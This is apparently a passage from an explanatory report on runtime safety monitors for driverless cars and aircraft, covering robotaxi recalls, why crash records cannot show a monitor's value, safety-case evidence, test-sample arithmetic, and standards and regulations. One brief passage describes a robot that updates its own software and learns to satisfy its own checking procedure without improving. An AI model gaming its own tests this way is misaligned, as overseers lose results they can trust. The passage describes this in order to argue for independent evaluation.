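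Zoox's recall followed an incident on 20 June, when an empty car drove into smoke that hid a fire scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out. Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may not detect heavy smoke, and that it knows of no other similar event. Zoox doesn't say what made the car brake. A separate collision monitor may have worked as intended, or the main software may have recognised the danger late.

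A monitor could give some protection without recognising smoke, by measuring how far the sensors can see and lowering the car's speed limit to match, as in the Perception Simplex example. The car might still get in the firefighters' way, but it would be less likely to hit them. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told the industry that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

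Zoox did name a monitor in an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A car that had stopped or was moving very slowly could lose track of a person lying beside it and then drive off. Zoox said that the risk didn't arise at higher speeds, partly because a "separate, parallel system" detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. This is close to what Koopman wanted after the Cruise accident, as long as the car stays still until someone has checked. But an impact detector doesn't respond if the person is lying beside the car without having been hit, so in that case the car depended on its main software.

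### Why the crash record can't settle the question

Waymo's crash record is strong despite these failures. In December 2025 the company claimed a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) gives Waymo's June figure as 92% fewer, and Rivers cites a more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. All three comparisons are Waymo's own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% fewer crashes is independent, but it covers a broader range of crashes, so it can't be used to confirm or contradict the claims about serious injuries.

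The crash record mostly leaves out the problems that led to the recalls. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the two dozen or so freeway incidents behind its recalls would not have counted even if some had ended in crashes. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that the data show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but that the cars often can't understand context.

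Even a perfect crash record for the whole car would not show what the monitor had contributed. Let r be the crash rate the controller would have without a monitor, c the monitor's coverage and m the rate of crashes that the monitor itself causes. The fleet's crash rate is then

R = r(1 − c) + m

Crash statistics give only R. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and the fleet has 8, a reduction of 92%. Without a monitor, the controller might also have caused 8, in which case the monitor prevented none. Or it might have caused 80, of which the monitor prevented 90%. It might also have caused 70, with the monitor preventing 63 and adding one of its own. All three fleets would have the same record, but if a fault disabled their monitors, they would have 8, 80 and 70 crashes over the same distance.

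Many other things affect R, including the maps, the cars' speeds, help from remote staff and the roads the cars avoid. Waymo could lower its crash rate by keeping its cars off flooded roads, without improving the controller or the monitor. An outside researcher can't separate these effects by comparing cars with and without the validation layer, because Waymo says the layer checks every path.

Auto GCAS acts so rarely and so late that investigators can examine each rescue individually, which makes it easier to judge whether the system prevented a crash. A driverless car's validation layer might reject a path long before a possible collision, when the controller could still have corrected itself or another driver could have moved out of the way. Even if Waymo published the number of paths its layer had rejected, readers could not tell from it how many accidents the layer had prevented.

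## What must be shown before a monitor is relied on?

A fleet's crash record doesn't show how much its monitor contributed, so a manufacturer that relies on the monitor has to justify it separately. Engineers do this in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument. For a monitor, the argument needs five claims:

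- The property that the monitor checks captures the hazard.
- The monitor detects a violation of that property in time.
- The fallback can keep the vehicle safe from that point on.
- The controller and the monitor do not fail together.
- False alarms are rare or mild enough to tolerate.

### Evidence for the claims

A monitor might brake when the gap to an obstacle shrinks to the stopping distance. No proof can show that this rule captures the hazard, because the proof starts from the rule. Engineers instead list situations that could hurt someone and check whether the rule would be broken before the harm occurs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, offers a starting list that includes debris, road works, police officers and emergency vehicles. The stopping-distance rule covers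 debris that the sensors can detect, but not a police officer's signal to stop.

Driving on real roads can reveal categories of dangerous mistakes missing from the list. If the controller's next 59 dangerous mistakes all belong to listed categories, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such mistakes fall outside the list.

Engineers can inject faults to test whether the monitor acts in time. They might delete a stopped car from the controller's list of objects, freeze a camera image or delay a command, then measure how long the vehicle takes to respond. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), a runtime-assurance standard written mainly for drones, requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It treats crossing the threshold at which the monitor intervenes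 as a normal event, but counts crossing an outer limit of safe operation as a failure of the whole protective system.

Injected faults cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Recorded drives add real glare, dirt and strange vehicles, and engineers can replay them to see when a monitor would have raised the alarm. But the car in a recording doesn't slow down when the monitor triggers the brakes, so a replay can't test the fallback.

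For the fallback, engineers can combine a proof about a model of the vehicle with braking tests on a track, and simulate cases that are too dangerous to stage. ASTM's method for combining this evidence uses two sets of operating conditions. Let M be the conditions in which engineers have verified that the monitor detects misbehaviour, and F the conditions in which they have verified that the fallback works. The protected conditions are

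D = M ∩ F

which means those that belong to both sets. Suppose engineers have verified the monitor at up to 25 metres per second in any weather, and the fallback at up to 30 metres per second on dry roads only. The vehicle then has protection only on dry roads, at up to 25 metres per second. (ASTM calls D the system's "coverage", but it is a range of conditions, not a share of accidents prevented.)

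ASTM requires designers to keep the system within D, so something has to detect when the vehicle is about to leave D. The EU rules require a driving system to detect when it reaches the limits of its permitted conditions, including rain, fog and poor light, and then to stop the vehicle. If a learned network is used to determine whether the road is wet, its errors can invalidate the proof about the fallback without triggering an alarm.

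Engineers can look for failures that the controller and monitor share by cutting the power to a common part, blocking a common sensor or corrupting a map that both use. These tests reveal failures caused by shared equipment, but not scenes in which both happen to fail. To find those scenes, engineers have to collect cases where the controller made mistakes and run the monitor on them.

Evidence about false alarms has to come mostly from ordinary driving. The monitor can run alongside the controller without intervening while engineers record when it would have acted. To show at 95% confidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, they have to run it for about 3,000 hours without one. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate but doesn't require it, and leaves the figure to the specification of the larger system.

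The tolerable rate depends on how harsh the fallback is. Under the EU rules, a vehicle making a fallback stop should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres at 4 metres per second squared, compared with 33 metres at 6, so the monitor has to act earlier for the gentler stop.

### How much testing the claims take

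Suppose engineers want to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of demands, the occasions when it has to act. Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles without a failure also works for independent demands. For a reliability of 99% and a confidence of 95%, it gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

so 299 demands without a miss support the claim at 95% confidence.

A good monitor can still fail this test. One that misses one demand in 1,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 299. Engineers can allow for one miss by planning 473 demands, or for two by planning 628. They have to decide this before they start, because testing until the result looks good makes a bad monitor more likely to pass. If they change the monitor after a miss, they need to start again with new demands.

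A similar calculation applies to claims about accidents per hour. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. To claim with 95% confidence that there are fewer than 10⁻⁸ accidents an hour, a manufacturer therefore needs about 300 million accident-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would take almost seven years to log that many.

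Leaving aside accidents that the monitor itself causes, the accident rate is the controller's rate of dangerous mistakes multiplied by the share of those mistakes that the monitor doesn't stop from causing accidents. Engineers can therefore test the controller and the monitor separately, which seems to make safety easier to show. The table shows three ways to reach an accident rate of 10⁻⁸, counting a failure of either the monitor or its fallback as a failure to stop the accident.

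| Controller's dangerous mistakes | Mistake-free hours needed | Highest miss rate | Demands needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 299 |

Each test gives 95% confidence in its own result, so engineers can have at least 90% confidence in the combination.

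This calculation doesn't assume that the controller and monitor fail independently, because the miss rate applies to the situations that the controller gets wrong. But those situations are rare. A controller that makes one dangerous mistake per million hours would need about 300 million hours on the road to make 299 of them. The other two rows also come to about 300 million hours. A monitor therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers can create such situations artificially and show that they resemble the real ones.

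Simulation can supply enough test demands. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) reports tests of neural networks that keep an unmanned aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Each simulated trip took about three minutes, so one simulator could run 299 demands in 15 hours and 30,000 in about two months.

### What makes the demands representative

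In a representative set of demands, each kind of situation appears as often as it does among the controller's errors, which may be very different from how often the vehicle meets it. The controller that misses stopped cars only in low sun makes 1% of its approaches in those conditions, so 299 ordinary approaches would include only about three useful tests. All 299 test approaches should therefore be in low sun.

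The demands also have to be independent. If engineers test a monitor on 30 small variations of each of ten scenes, and it responds the same way to every variation of a scene, the 300 tests give only ten independent results. Ten successes support a miss rate below 26%, while 300 independent successes would support one below 1%.

An efficient search for weaknesses doesn't produce a representative sample. He and Schumann's tool picks new simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where each run is most informative. This can find problems in few runs, but it tests borderline cases much more often than they occur in service. Engineers can use such a search to find and fix faults, then draw a fresh random sample for the statistics.

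A test set may also leave out some kinds of situation. One of the hand-made training sets that He and Schumann examined contained typical trips down the runway, but none in which the aircraft entered halfway along. Suppose a test set omits situations that make up 2% of real demands, and the monitor misses all of them. Then 299 successes on the other kinds support only the claim that the overall miss rate is below about 3%, and further tests of the same kinds cannot bring that limit below 2%.

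Simulated demands must also affect the sensors and brakes as real ones would. UN News reports that the new UN rules require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria. Engineers can check a simulator by staging some of its scenes on a track and comparing when the monitor acts and where the vehicle stops in the two tests.

### Retesting after an update

Each set of demands represents the mistakes of one version of the controller. A new version may make different mistakes and may reduce the monitor's coverage, as happened in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, so engineers need to test the monitor again with each new version.

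Some of the old evidence remains valid. A proof that holds for any controller still applies, and so do braking tests if the vehicle and its permitted conditions stay the same. But engineers have to measure the miss rate again. They also have to recheck false alarms, because a controller that has learned to leave smaller gaps may trigger the monitor more often.

ASTM presents easier upgrades as a benefit of runtime assurance, because designers can change the unverified software after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the safety case rests on proofs about the monitor and fallback, but an upgrade removes part of the evidence if the case rests on a measured miss rate. For cars, a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system as a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. It also says regulated safety systems don't keep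 training on the road.

Running new simulated demands may take only days, but measuring the controller's own rate of mistakes takes much longer. A company with 3,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need 83 days to complete 3 million hours. If it updated the software every month, no version would reach that total. The company could count hours driven by earlier versions only if it had other evidence that the new version was no worse.

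Good records at least show which software version made a mistake. The EU rules require vehicles to record the version with every detected collision, emergency manoeuvre and system failure.

Tests can also lose their value. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that update their own software. A robot that also judged changes to its own checking procedure could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. The paper therefore proposes an outside evaluator, with tests that the robot cannot read, train on or change. If the evaluator adds new tests, it must either run earlier versions on them too or compare versions on a fixed subset. The demands used to test a monitor need similar protection. A controller trained on them will probably stop making those particular mistakes, so the demands will no longer represent the mistakes it still makes.

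### The rules in late 2026

The most detailed rules for monitors are voluntary. They include ASTM F3269 for aircraft and ISO 26262 for electronic safety in cars. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a guide to the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a roadmap for AI safety. The EU's vehicle rules are law, and a UN regulation has yet to take effect.

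| Document | Does it bind? | What a monitor can stand in for | How it treats a learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Not by itself | Conventional verification of the controller | The monitor must itself meet the required level of assurance |
| ISO 26262 | Not by itself, though carmakers widely follow it | Some or all of the strictest development requirements on the controller | No special method for learned software |
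| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Part of the safety argument for an AI component | As an AI component that needs its own argument |
| UL 4600 | Not by itself | Whatever the safety case can justify | The safety case has to justify it |
| EASA guidance | No | Gaps in the evidence about a learned component | As another learned component |
| FAA roadmap | No | Nothing specific | No specific approval route |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, in the EU | No stated substitution in its performance requirements | No separate performance requirements |
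| UN regulation | Not yet | Whatever the safety case can justify | The safety case would have to justify it |

ASTM's standard allows the controller to be software that nobody has verified to aviation standards, provided that the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the component that checks their inputs all meet the assurance level that a safety assessment requires. The standard also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

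A neural network would be hard to qualify as the monitor because, as He and Schumann explain, the main standard for flight software covers only traditional programs. A network could still supply data to a conventional monitor, but ASTM requires range and consistency checks on unverified data before the monitor uses it. These checks can confirm that a compass reading lies between 0 and 360 degrees, but not that a network has listed every obstacle.

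He and Schumann extend ASTM's design by letting the monitor switch from one neural network to another before it switches to a conventional fallback. They argue that the monitor can ensure the second network performs safely. Switching networks may keep the aircraft working normally for longer, but the second network doesn't meet ASTM's definition of a fallback, which has to be assured in its own right.

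ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can split a D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, for example as B and B or C and A. They can also assign the whole D requirement to the monitor and develop the controller under ordinary quality management. The letters describe how rigorously engineers have to develop each part, so multiplying two B ratings doesn't give a combined failure rate. The split also doesn't show that the monitor will catch a network's misreading of the road, because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions and a network can misread the road without malfunctioning.

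ISO/PAS 8800 addresses that gap by extending safety engineering to the errors of AI components. UL 4600 is broader and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer, which has to support its claims with evidence. Under either document, a second network used as a monitor would still need scrutiny.

According to He and Schumann, EASA's 2021 guidance says applicants should provide measurable guarantees of how well a network will perform on new data. They should then decide whether the evidence about its training and explainability is sufficient or whether they need further measures to reduce the risk. A monitor could be one such measure, but it adds to the evidence about the network instead of replacing it. The FAA's roadmap sets a direction for future work and doesn't provide a way to certify a learned controller. An FAA employee was among the group (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues)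 that explained the reasoning behind ASTM's revision, but this doesn't make the standard an FAA rule.

The EU rules exempt fully automated vehicles from the systems that check whether a driver is available. As adopted in 2022, they require the driving system to diagnose its own faults and stop safely if it can no longer drive. Their performance requirements don't call for a separate monitor. They cover missed detections as well as malfunctions, so a misread road is within their scope. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, and the vehicle as a whole must not pose more risk than a manually driven one in comparable service. A manufacturer could meet that test without measuring the monitor's contribution. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026.

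The 2022 text also leaves the vehicle some freedom after a crash. The vehicle must aim to stop and reach a stable condition that reduces the risk of another crash. It can resume normal driving only after self-checks, or a human operator where there is one, confirm that it is safe. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over as part of its fallback, so this restriction might not have prevented the dragging.

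The UN regulation was adopted in June, but its legal status is not fully settled. In a notice dated 30 July, United Nations (2026) explains that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it won't bind countries that object or choose not to apply it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a parallel text falls under a separate 1998 agreement. The United States belongs only to that agreement, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* sought public views on the text before the government settled its position.

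The draft global regulation requires a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. A manufacturer can therefore present a monitor as part of its evidence, but the approval authority must judge whether, for example, 299 simulated demands are representative.

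China has set more specific rules for the fallback. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a car that can no longer drive itself must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Manufacturers selling there will therefore need evidence that their fallback can change lanes safely, which requires working sensors and steering as well as brakes.
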